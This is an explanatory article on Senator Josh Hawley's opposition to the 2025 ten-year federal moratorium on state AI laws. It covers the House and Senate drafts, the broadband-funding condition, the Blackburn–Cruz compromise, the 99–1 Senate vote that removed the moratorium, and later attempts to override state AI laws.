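# Josh Hawley's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

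## What the moratorium would have done

In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opposed a moratorium in his own party's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in May. Senators rewrote the moratorium several times, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

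The moratorium would have used federal law to override state AI laws, which is known as preemption, without replacing them with federal rules. By June 2025, state lawmakers had filed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 measures, according to figures Tuquero (2025) gathered for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Supporters argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in their race with China.

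Republicans were moving the budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets such bills pass the Senate by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under reconciliation, the Byrd rule bars provisions without a real budgetary effect. If a provision breaks the rule and a senator objects, keeping it in the bill takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who in 2025 was Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on which provisions comply.

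Even if the Senate parliamentarian clears a provision, senators can still remove it during the vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before the Senate's final vote. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech noted in *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) that a simple majority would be enough to strip the moratorium at that stage. Democrats would therefore need only a few Republicans to join them.

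### The House text

The House passed its version of the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201 would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c), the moratorium, would have barred state and local governments for ten years after the bill became law from enforcing any of their own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" that had "entered into interstate commerce".

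The last of those categories, automated decision systems, is broad. The bill defines such a system as any computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making", and the process may use nothing more advanced than "statistical modeling" or "data analytics". The moratorium might therefore have covered a law on the formulas that insurers use to set premiums, even if no one would call those formulas AI.

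Under the moratorium, states could still have passed new AI laws but could not have enforced them. A background document from the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that few legislatures would therefore pass any.

One of the exemptions covered any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". House Republicans added it shortly before the vote, along with the words about interstate commerce. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material.

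The other exemption is harder to read. It has three conditions:

- the law's "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning so that people adopt it faster;
- the law places no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling or civil liability, for example) unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on other systems that do a comparable job;
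- any fee or bond is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

The word "and" joins the three conditions, so, taken literally, a state law had to meet all of them. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first, since no legislature writes one mainly to speed up AI. Supporters did not read it that way. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at a House hearing that states could still use laws on fraud and deception as long as those laws did not target AI specifically, the IAPP reported. His reading makes better sense of the second condition, which would otherwise have almost no effect. But the wording was loose enough to invite lawsuits, and by the end of June Senate drafters had put an "or" between the first two conditions in the text of the short-lived Blackburn–Cruz compromise (the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence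 Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*).

MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* sorted state laws by how likely the moratorium was to block them. The moratorium would almost certainly have blocked Colorado's broad 2024 law on AI developers and users, as well as narrower rules on chatbot disclosure, discriminatory hiring software and the use of AI to set rents. It would probably also have blocked rules on self-driving cars, facial recognition and disclaimers on political deepfakes. Economic incentives for AI, general anti-discrimination law and rules on a state government's own use of AI would probably have stayed in force.

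Utah requires businesses to disclose when a consumer is dealing with a generative AI system, such as a chatbot, and can hold them liable if they do not and the system breaks consumer protection law. Under the House text, the law could have stayed on the books, but for ten years Utah could not have acted against a company merely for failing to disclose that customers were talking to a chatbot. The exemption for general laws would not have applied, because the disclosure duty covers only AI. The exemption for crimes could have applied only if Utah had attached a criminal penalty. If the chatbot had also cheated customers, the state could still have used its general law against deceptive practices, at least on Obernolte's reading.

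The moratorium would also have treated criminal and civil laws on deepfakes differently. A state that makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake could have kept prosecuting. A civil rule like Wisconsin's, which requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content, would probably have lapsed.

### The rewrite as a funding condition

The House text had only a weak connection to the budget. Its defenders argued that state regulation might interfere with the $500 million modernization program, but MultiState reported that some observers were skeptical. Their skepticism seems fair, since the money was for the Commerce Department's own computers, which have little to do with a Colorado law on hiring software.

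Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on June 5. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) explains that the rule can allow policy that is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. If states promise not to enforce their AI laws in return for federal money, that promise becomes a term of a grant.

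For the grant, Cruz used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a fund of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. His text added $500 million to the program and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure.

*The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (Center for American Progress, 2025) argues that the first draft of the moratorium would have bound even states that turned down BEAD money. Committee Republicans presented the moratorium as a condition that a state could escape by refusing the money. Subsection (p) withheld BEAD money from any state "not in compliance with subsection (q)". But subsection (q), the moratorium itself, did not mention money. It barred every "eligible entity", which in the BEAD statute means every state, from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The think tank opposed the moratorium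 on policy grounds, but its reading of the draft is hard to fault. Cruz's draft also left out the House exemption for criminal laws, as the Center for American Progress later pointed out.

Cruz's staff then rewrote subsection (q) so that it applied only to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law. They also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it would still have lasted ten years.

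### The rulings, and the argument over $42 billion

In her first ruling, on Saturday, June 21, MacDonough found that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule. According to Axios (2025), it helped that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) now estimated a small budgetary effect for the individual parts, and that the text set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk contracts for AI infrastructure.

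Cruz published the text on June 25, immediately starting a dispute over how much money states would risk by keeping their AI laws. A one-page summary from his Senate Commerce Committee, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described the pause as voluntary, with a state required to stop enforcing its laws "if - and only if" it took a share of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text held the whole $42 billion hostage.

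The dispute was about what it means to "obligate" money. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had already obligated the original fund by legally committing a sum to each state, from $27 million for the Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas. States still needed further approvals to draw on most of it, as a former NTIA chief counsel explained (Weiner, 2025, *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*). No state had yet committed money to the companies that would build the networks.

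Cruz's office argued that a condition on money obligated in future could not affect money already obligated, and told Broadband Breakfast that the CBO had confirmed this (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). Critics pointed to the words "this section", which in context meant the entire BEAD statute. Weiner observed that the drafters could easily have referred to the paragraph with the new $500 million instead. The text also required every state to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause, whether or not it had asked for new money.

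Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with Cruz that the condition on new grants covered only new money (Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*). But a separate clause, which applied to all $42.45 billion, let the Commerce Department "deobligate", or take back, the grants of a state that broke the pause. A state that accepted a little of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its whole broadband allocation. A state that accepted none faced less risk, but if the department withdrew its grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state could get the money back only by agreeing to the pause.

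This seems the best account of the June 25 text. On this reading, Cruz's assurance was too strong, and Cantwell's claim that all broadband money would freeze at once was uncertain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have applied the clause, weakened Cruz's case by writing that the bill created "a single national standard for AI". A voluntary program could hardly do that unless every state joined.

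Cruz and Cantwell met MacDonough on the evening of June 25. The next day Cantwell told reporters that the parliamentarian had asked for a rewrite, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. A source told Axios for *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) that the problem was uncertainty about which funds the condition covered. Hawley called the reopened review "unusual but wonderful", while Cruz's office declined to discuss it.

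In her last ruling, on Friday, June 27, she affirmed that the provision complied. Senate Republicans released a new draft the same day. The Center for American Progress acknowledged in an update to *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that the new draft resolved nearly all the objections about existing BEAD money.

The clawback remained in a narrower form. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that, as the provision stood on June 30, the department could take back a state's broadband money only if the state had received some of the new funding and then violated the moratorium. Cantwell now argued that Lutnick could force the new money on states by refusing to approve any broadband plan that left it out. Cruz's office answered that she was "still wrong".

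The Senate version replaced the ban with a condition on federal broadband funding, so Utah could have kept its chatbot law by putting that money at risk. How much it would have risked was disputed. NTIA had obligated $317 million to the state. According to Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, which uses Utah as its example, the June 25 text would have frozen the entire sum until the state certified that it had stopped enforcing its AI laws. If Utah refused, NTIA could have taken the money back and given it to states that had agreed to the pause.

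On Cruz's reading, Utah would have lost only its share of the new fund. The bill did not set that share, but if NTIA had divided the $475 million left after the set-aside in the same proportions as the original program, Utah would have received about $3.5 million. A state could turn that down without much difficulty. Accepting it would have meant suspending the disclosure law and putting the $317 million at risk if Utah broke the pause. Arnold and Bullock thought companies could probably have enforced the agreement too, so a chatbot firm that Utah sued for failing to disclose might have cited the pause in its defense.

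## Hawley's case against it, May and June 2025

Hawley came out against the moratorium in May, before Cruz tied it to broadband funding, and his main objections applied to both versions. He was already a critic of large technology companies. In a 2021 book he compared them to the monopolies of the Gilded Age, and in April 2025 he spoke about what his office called their "monopolistic tendencies" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Calls for 'Liberty and Prosperity-Enhancing' Future at Tech Conference*, 2025). He made his case against the moratorium in a series of short remarks to reporters.

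### Individual rights

In late May, as the bill moved to the Senate, Hawley argued against the moratorium on the grounds of individual rights. "I thought we were the party of individual rights," he told the Washington news site NOTUS in *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*. He mentioned a person's right to protect personally identifiable information and an artist's right to protect "their art, songs or writing". He said the moratorium would stop states from protecting these people when Congress should be giving individuals more rights.

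The usual example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from AI imitations of their voices and likenesses. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, centered her own opposition to the moratorium on that law.

Supporters of the moratorium mostly accepted that artists and consumers deserved protection but denied that the moratorium would remove it. Cruz said the ELVIS Act was "explicitly and unambiguously excluded" because the text did not cover laws of general applicability, according to The Daily BS's *Ted Cruz fears GOP senators' attempt to scrap provision in Trump's megabill* (2025). Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee went further on June 27, saying in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that the text preserved state authority over likeness and the right of publicity, and that a state taking the new money could keep "tech-neutral"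 laws on privacy and child safety.

Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thanked the drafters for their revisions but wrote on X that the definitions and the preemption were still too broad. In the post, which the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted, he raised the state's Information Protection Act and its ability to deal with unforeseen AI problems.

This was largely a factual dispute about how courts would apply the moratorium's wording. Hawley's complaint was strongest against the House bill, which did not mention likeness and had a badly worded exemption for general laws. Cruz's drafters had addressed part of this complaint by late June. But the exemption would help a state only if judges agreed that its law was general, and companies would have had a strong incentive to argue that it wasn't. According to Brodkin (2025), in *Ted Cruz can't get all Republicans to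 back his fight*, Skrmetti predicted at a mid-June press conference that large technology companies would argue that the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case over a product with an AI component.

At the same event, Nick Brown, Washington State's Democratic attorney general, listed three of his state's deepfake laws that he thought would become invalid. They cover imitations of political candidates, fabricated sexual images, and forged likenesses used to harm or defraud others.

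Hawley also objected to the drafting, calling the measure "extremely broadly written" in a June 12 interview with Whitford and Hughes (2025), published in *US senators criticize state AI law moratorium as negotiations continue*. The criticism was fair because the measure's definition of automated decision systems could cover an insurer's pricing formula.

### Federalism

In May Hawley told Business Insider that "just as a matter of federalism" he would want states to "try out different regimes that they think will work for their state". The Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into 'big, beautiful bill' could be deleted* quoted the interview later that month. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, made a similar case to NOTUS for letting the states write some rules and then seeing which would work nationally.

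Hawley told Business Insider that AI needed "some sensible oversight that will protect people's liberties", but did not say whether Washington or the states should provide it. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, another Republican opponent, did not want a federal standard for the time being. Blackburn would have accepted preemption once a national standard was in place, according to Axios' *Where the dividing lines fall on the state AI pause* (2025). Hawley's remarks in May are compatible with either position.

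Supporters mainly replied that 50 sets of rules would be unworkable. Obernolte asked a House committee to imagine a federal agency having to navigate a "labyrinth" of 50 state regulations, and said Congress was putting private companies in that position. Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice president, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*.

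Cruz also answered on constitutional grounds. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and he called AI "quintessentially commerce between the states" in The Hill's newsletter *GOP squares off over AI ban* (2025). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that AI was interstate commerce and that a "hodgepodge" of state rules would cause real problems.

Cruz had a strong case that Congress has the power to override state AI laws, since companies sell the same AI systems across the country. But Hawley questioned whether Congress should use that power. Congress's power to replace state rules with a national one is a weak reason to block them for ten years without a national rule in their place.

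The extent of the patchwork of state laws was also disputed. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* referred to "over 1,000 AI-related laws", but that was roughly the number of bills filed in 2025, and states had adopted only about 75 measures. The Verge's *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* reported that states enacted 84 of about 500 bills in 2024. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposed the moratorium, described the resulting laws as "very far from a patchwork" and more like a list of targeted rules against the worst companies.

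The supporters would have done better to point to the trend. The number of bills had doubled in a year, and by June states had passed almost as many new laws as in all of the previous year. But a correct count would not have settled the argument, because Hawley and Obernolte were describing the same situation, and how much it is worth to let states try different rules is a question of values. If Colorado and Texas regulate hiring software differently, a company selling in both has to comply with two sets of rules, but Congress can see which works better.

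Cruz tried to claim that benefit for his own side. At a Senate hearing on May 8, he asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" on state AI regulation. Altman was not sure what that meant, but said that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great. States could not have enforced their AI laws during that decade, so people would probably have learned little about them.

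At a House hearing covered in the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Obernolte made a better argument for acting early. He said states that had already written privacy laws felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had blocked a federal privacy law the year before. He expected the same on AI if Congress let the states go first. This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants a national standard, but the moratorium did not contain one, and companies would have had less reason to press Congress for one with state laws already suspended.

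### A favor to corporations

Hawley called the moratorium "a huge giveaway to some of the worst corporate actors out there". PYMNTS's *Senate Shoots Down 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations*, published on July 1, attributes the quotation to the Financial Times but does not give the day he said it. Hawley named no companies in the quotation. In May, Jody Calemine of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had more specifically called the moratorium "a big favor to Big Tech" that left workers unprotected.

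Supporters said the moratorium would mainly benefit small companies. Obernolte made this point in the House, and the American Innovators Network, a lobby for startups, said that complying with many state regimes "on a paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. The network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* also denied that companies were trying to escape regulation altogether. Kak called the concern for startups a "smokescreen".

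The startups' argument makes economic sense, because a company needs much the same legal advice on a Colorado statute whether it has ten employees or 100,000, and the cost is a greater burden on the small one. But this does not refute Hawley, because the moratorium had no size limit, and Microsoft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other large interests wanted it too. It could have saved a startup legal fees while letting a much larger company escape liability for a product used by millions, and its supporters did not explain why helping the startup required protecting the larger company.

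Supporters of the moratorium also answered critics by citing competition with China. Rounds said that slowing AI development would give America's adversaries "a leg up". Cruz told Republicans that a vote to remove the moratorium would be "a massive gift to communist China". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, said in The Texas Tribune that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down".

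The moratorium's supporters offered little evidence of how much state laws were slowing American companies. Several of the endorsements that Cruz's committee collected mention China or American leadership in AI, but none includes an estimate of the delay. A strict law in a large state could plausibly slow some products, but the moratorium would also have suspended laws like Utah's rule on disclosing chatbots, which seems less likely to affect the race with China.

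Hawley asked who would gain from faster development and did not engage much with the point about China. He told reporters in mid-June, "I'm only for AI if it's good for the people," and cited the disruption that AI might bring to the job market (The Hill, *AI moratorium sparks GOP battle over states' rights*, 2025). Cruz considered fast development a public good in itself because it brought jobs and kept the country ahead. Hawley wanted proof that ordinary workers would share in the benefits, so more data on compliance costs would not have settled their disagreement.

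Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed the moratorium in 2024, thought Republican distrust of the industry decided the matter. He said "the animus surrounding Big Tech" was "the differentiating factor", according to an Associated Press report that Cheddar ran as *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. That fits Hawley, who expected the companies to use a pause to their advantage. A senator who trusted them might have accepted one while Congress worked on a law.

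### From a vow to a letter

Hawley's first move against the moratorium was to tell NOTUS in late May, "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that." He added that it would reach the president's desk only over his "firm opposition".

By June 6, the day after Cruz released the broadband version, Hawley planned to draft an amendment with Democrats to remove the new language and to force a vote on it during the vote-a-rama if the bill reached the floor with the moratorium still in it, a spokesperson confirmed to Roll Call. Hawley said the moratorium "better be out", according to Caldwell (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill*. His office confirmed the plan again to Axios on June 9.

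Some Republicans threatened to go further than Hawley, who planned to offer an amendment. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would vote against the whole bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium in it, which mattered because the House had passed its version by a single vote. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who also opposed the moratorium, said in the Washington Examiner's *AI provision in 'big, beautiful bill' splits Republicans* that party leaders would give way only if members refused to vote for a bill that contained it. But with Democratic votes, Hawley's amendment could remove the moratorium without bringing down his party's budget.

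On June 23, two days after the parliamentarian first cleared the moratorium, Hawley told NOTUS that he did not know whether enough Republicans would support his amendment. He said only that "all options are on the table". Cruz told the same outlet he was confident that the moratorium would stay in the bill.

Hawley sounded more determined the next day on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump who opposed the moratorium. He promised that if opponents could not get it out of the budget bill, they would "come back with another bill on the floor that will strip it out". Taken literally, this was a much weaker threat than the amendment, because a separate bill would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the signature of a president whose advisers had backed the moratorium.

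On June 25, Blackburn led a letter with Hawley and Paul asking John Thune, the Senate majority leader, to drop the moratorium from the bill. Hawley told Punchbowl News that he wanted to "take this out now" and avoid having to deal with it on the floor.

Thune did not agree to drop the moratorium. He said he expected "some version of it in the bill", though senators' objections might lead to changes, according to PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025). On the day of the letter, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, published a poll in which Americans opposed a moratorium by three to one, and Trump voters by two to one.

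Among other Republicans, Jim Banks of Indiana said he was "torn", and John Curtis of Utah disliked federal limits on states but had not decided how to vote. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota told Punchbowl he opposed Cruz's proposal. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, expected Hawley and Cantwell to join Blackburn in sponsoring an amendment. By Punchbowl's count, Hawley, Blackburn, Paul and Cramer could defeat the moratorium with 51 votes if all 47 Democrats joined them.

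## The Senate vote of July 1, 2025

### The votes needed

The 47 Democrats, counting two independents who sided with them, needed four of the 53 Republicans to strike the moratorium. Three would only have produced a tie, and a tied amendment fails unless the vice president, then the Republican JD Vance, votes for it. According to the Congressional Record (2025), other amendments on school vouchers, airport safety and money for the White House budget office each failed 50 to 50 during the same session, with three Republicans joining the Democrats.

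The Texas Tribune had named four firm Republican opponents of the moratorium: Hawley, Blackburn, Paul and Johnson. Cramer had also come out against it, and News From The States expected Jerry Moran of Kansas to vote against it. Rick Scott of Florida had expressed concerns, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Opponents therefore appeared to have enough votes, but few to spare if party leaders pressed the less committed senators.

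Opponents told Obsolete they feared that even if senators voted to strike the moratorium, Thune would restore it in a "wraparound amendment". Leaders offer this package of the majority's priorities at the end, and it often passes on party lines. A Republican who had voted to strike the moratorium would then have had to vote against the whole package to keep the moratorium out.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

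Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act. On Sunday, June 29, the two senators submitted an amendment that cut the pause from ten years to five but kept the link to broadband funding.

The compromise also let states go on enforcing certain kinds of general law, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness", and common law, which judges develop through their rulings. But the exemption applied only to laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

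Opponents focused on those five words. Cantwell collected their objections in a Senate Commerce Committee release, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on them is probably disproportionate. The institute thought the comma before the burden test made it more likely that the test covered every item on the list, though Cruz's side might have replied that it covered only the last item, common law. The institute also considered common law too general to burden AI disproportionately, so a test limited to common law would have little effect.

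A coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same point about child safety laws. States had written many of those laws in response to algorithms and AI, so they burden AI systems by design. The AFL-CIO objected that companies could also use the test against ordinary fraud or negligence claims.

The institute's reading seems better. A judge might have hesitated to conclude that Congress had named likeness laws in an exemption but suspended them anyway, but companies could have raised the question in repeated lawsuits. Blackburn was giving up her opposition in return for protecting a particular law, and the compromise did not reliably protect it.

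Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields online platforms from much of the liability for users' posts. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the deal "a wolf in sheep's clothing". He and Cantwell filed an amendment on June 30 to remove the moratorium altogether. On the right, Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

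The compromise addressed some of the concerns Hawley had raised in May about artists, at least on paper. It did much less to address his federalism argument, since states that took the money would still have had to stop enforcing most of their AI-specific rules for five years.

### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

Blackburn abandoned the deal late on Monday, less than 24 hours after making it, Andrews reported for the IAPP in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She said the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). As in her earlier remarks, she left room for preemption later, but she wanted Congress to pass preemptive federal laws on children's safety and online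 privacy before it blocked the states.

She then joined Cantwell in offering the amendment that Cantwell had introduced with Markey earlier that day, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Its operative text, "Strike section 40012," removed the $500 million as well as the pause attached to it.

Early on Tuesday morning, Cruz called up the compromise and immediately withdrew it. He told the Senate that it had been "set to pass" a few hours before and that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, so he suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

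Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. In her speech she said Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI imitations, while the states had acted to protect children and performers. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He had said on Sunday that his decision not to run again gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. That remark was about his retirement and does not explain his vote. He also planned to vote against the whole budget bill, according to The Washington Times (2025).

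### Hawley's part in the vote

Hawley voted for Blackburn's amendment, which the Senate voted on instead of the one he had planned. Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke on the amendment, according to the Congressional Record.

It is less clear whether Hawley cosponsored the amendment. Blackburn offered it "for herself and Ms. Cantwell". Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* also names Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, among the senators who offered it. Bill Sponsor (2025), a site that tracks legislation, lists nine sponsors, so Hawley could have been one of the other five. Blumenthal had expected him to sign on, but the main accounts of the vote do not mention him as a cosponsor.

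Later that day Hawley voted for the budget bill. Collins, Paul and Tillis voted against it, leaving the Senate tied 50 to 50, and Vance broke the tie. The bill would have failed without Hawley's vote, so he, like every other Republican who voted for it, had a great deal of leverage. He had not made his vote depend on the moratorium.

That narrow margin also made it risky for leaders to restore the moratorium at the last minute. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina offered the Republicans' final package of changes, which also passed only on Vance's tie-breaking vote, with Hawley in favor. The package did not restore the moratorium, but if it had, either Hawley or Blackburn alone could have defeated it by voting no. The bill became law on July 4 without the moratorium.

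### What 99 to 1 measured

Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium. So did Rounds, who had defended it, and Thune, who had said the week before that the way to lead in AI was with "a light touch", according to PYMNTS. Blackburn later presented the tally as a sign of rare agreement in Congress (*On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*), but there is little reason to think any of these three had come to prefer 50 sets of state rules.

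By the time of the vote, Cruz had given up on keeping the moratorium. A Republican who voted to keep it would almost certainly have lost and would have gone on record against laws protecting children and musicians. If Blackburn had accepted a voice vote, the amendment would still have passed, but there would be no vote count to cite.

A better estimate of the opposition is 54 senators, or 55 with Scott. This counts the 47 Democrats and the seven Republicans who had taken a position before the deal collapsed or who helped offer the final amendment (Hawley, Blackburn, Paul, Johnson, Cramer, Moran and Collins). The count is rough, and some of these senators might have accepted a narrower moratorium. It suggests that a small majority opposed this particular proposal, but it is little evidence of how many senators opposed preemption in general, which its supporters soon tried again to pass.

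The 99-1 vote showed how little most Republicans were prepared to risk for the moratorium. It had been a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Once it was clearly going to lose, only one Republican senator voted to keep it.

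### Why the moratorium lost

Cruz blamed "outside interests", among them China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, other liberal politicians and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten. This is the least convincing explanation, because Democrats had opposed the moratorium all along and Newsom had no sway over the Republicans whose votes Cruz needed. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, pointed out that Cruz did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also objected.

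The Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban on state AI laws* (2025) focuses on those Republicans and describes how a campaign by conservatives wore down support as the vote approached. Davis went on Bannon's show to attack an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and urged viewers to call their senators. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against it.

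Blackburn's floor remarks support much of this account. She said the compromise had failed to protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, and mentioned House members who were worried about the language. There is less evidence for Davis's personal influence. He told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. But if Cruz described his conversation with the president accurately, Trump liked the compromise and was not neutral in private.

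Republicans also had practical reasons to object. Axios reported that some valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to popular broadband grants. Cruz had added that threat to satisfy the Byrd rule. It kept the moratorium in the bill but gave senators from rural states a new reason to oppose it.

The moratorium was also hurt by its lack of federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked. Obernolte, who became one of its main defenders in the House, had told a technology conference in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing," according to Obsolete. Blackburn would have found it harder to reject a proposal with some federal protections for children and artists, though such a proposal would also have been much harder to fit into a budget bill.

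Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, said that only hours before the vote it had looked as though it might survive. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily". That is doubtful, because opponents could still have won without Blackburn if Hawley, Paul, Johnson and one more Republican had stayed opposed. But a shorter pause with more exemptions might have satisfied less committed opponents, and Blackburn's support would have made a vote for it easier to defend. Her change of mind was probably the immediate cause of the defeat, and the campaign by state officials and conservative groups probably did much to bring it about.

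### How much credit Hawley deserves

Hawley was one of the few Republican senators to oppose the moratorium early and in public. Opponents could name only about four firm Republican votes, so his was hard to replace. His planned amendment and the letter to Thune also gave leaders reason to expect a fight on the floor.

A political consultant who advised opponents of the moratorium told Obsolete that Republican critics fell into two groups, those "like Hawley" who disliked special treatment for large technology companies and those who cared about states' rights. Hawley had made both arguments, which may have made him useful to a coalition that needed both groups. But there is no direct evidence that he changed another senator's vote.

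Blackburn mattered more than Hawley in the final two days. She negotiated the compromise, ended it and led the amendment that passed, and Sanders credited her with "leading the charge". The Associated Press account of the conservative campaign does not mention Hawley. Cantwell's press release on her own efforts lists a joint event with Blackburn in June but nothing with Hawley, though it is not a complete history.

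By the end, opponents could probably have replaced Hawley's vote with one from Cramer, Moran or Collins. His main contribution came earlier, when he helped show that enough Republicans might break with their leaders to make an amendment worth offering. He also remained opposed while Blackburn was negotiating, and News From The States still listed him among the Republicans expected to vote against the moratorium. If Blackburn had kept to her deal, opponents would have needed his vote far more than they did in the 99 to 1 result.

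## Hawley on later attempts to override state AI laws

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months of the Senate's 99–1 vote. Hawley argued at length against their first new attempt but said much less about the 2026 proposals, some of which would have replaced state laws with federal rules. He also wrote several federal AI bills during this period, which help show whether he objects to all preemption or only to preemption without strong federal rules.

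### The defense bill

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. They published no text, so the public could not tell which state laws the provision would override or what it would exempt. Trump asked Congress to keep the provision, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed it, and more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress to object.

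By December 2 the leaders had given up on using the NDAA to override state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" but that they were looking for another.

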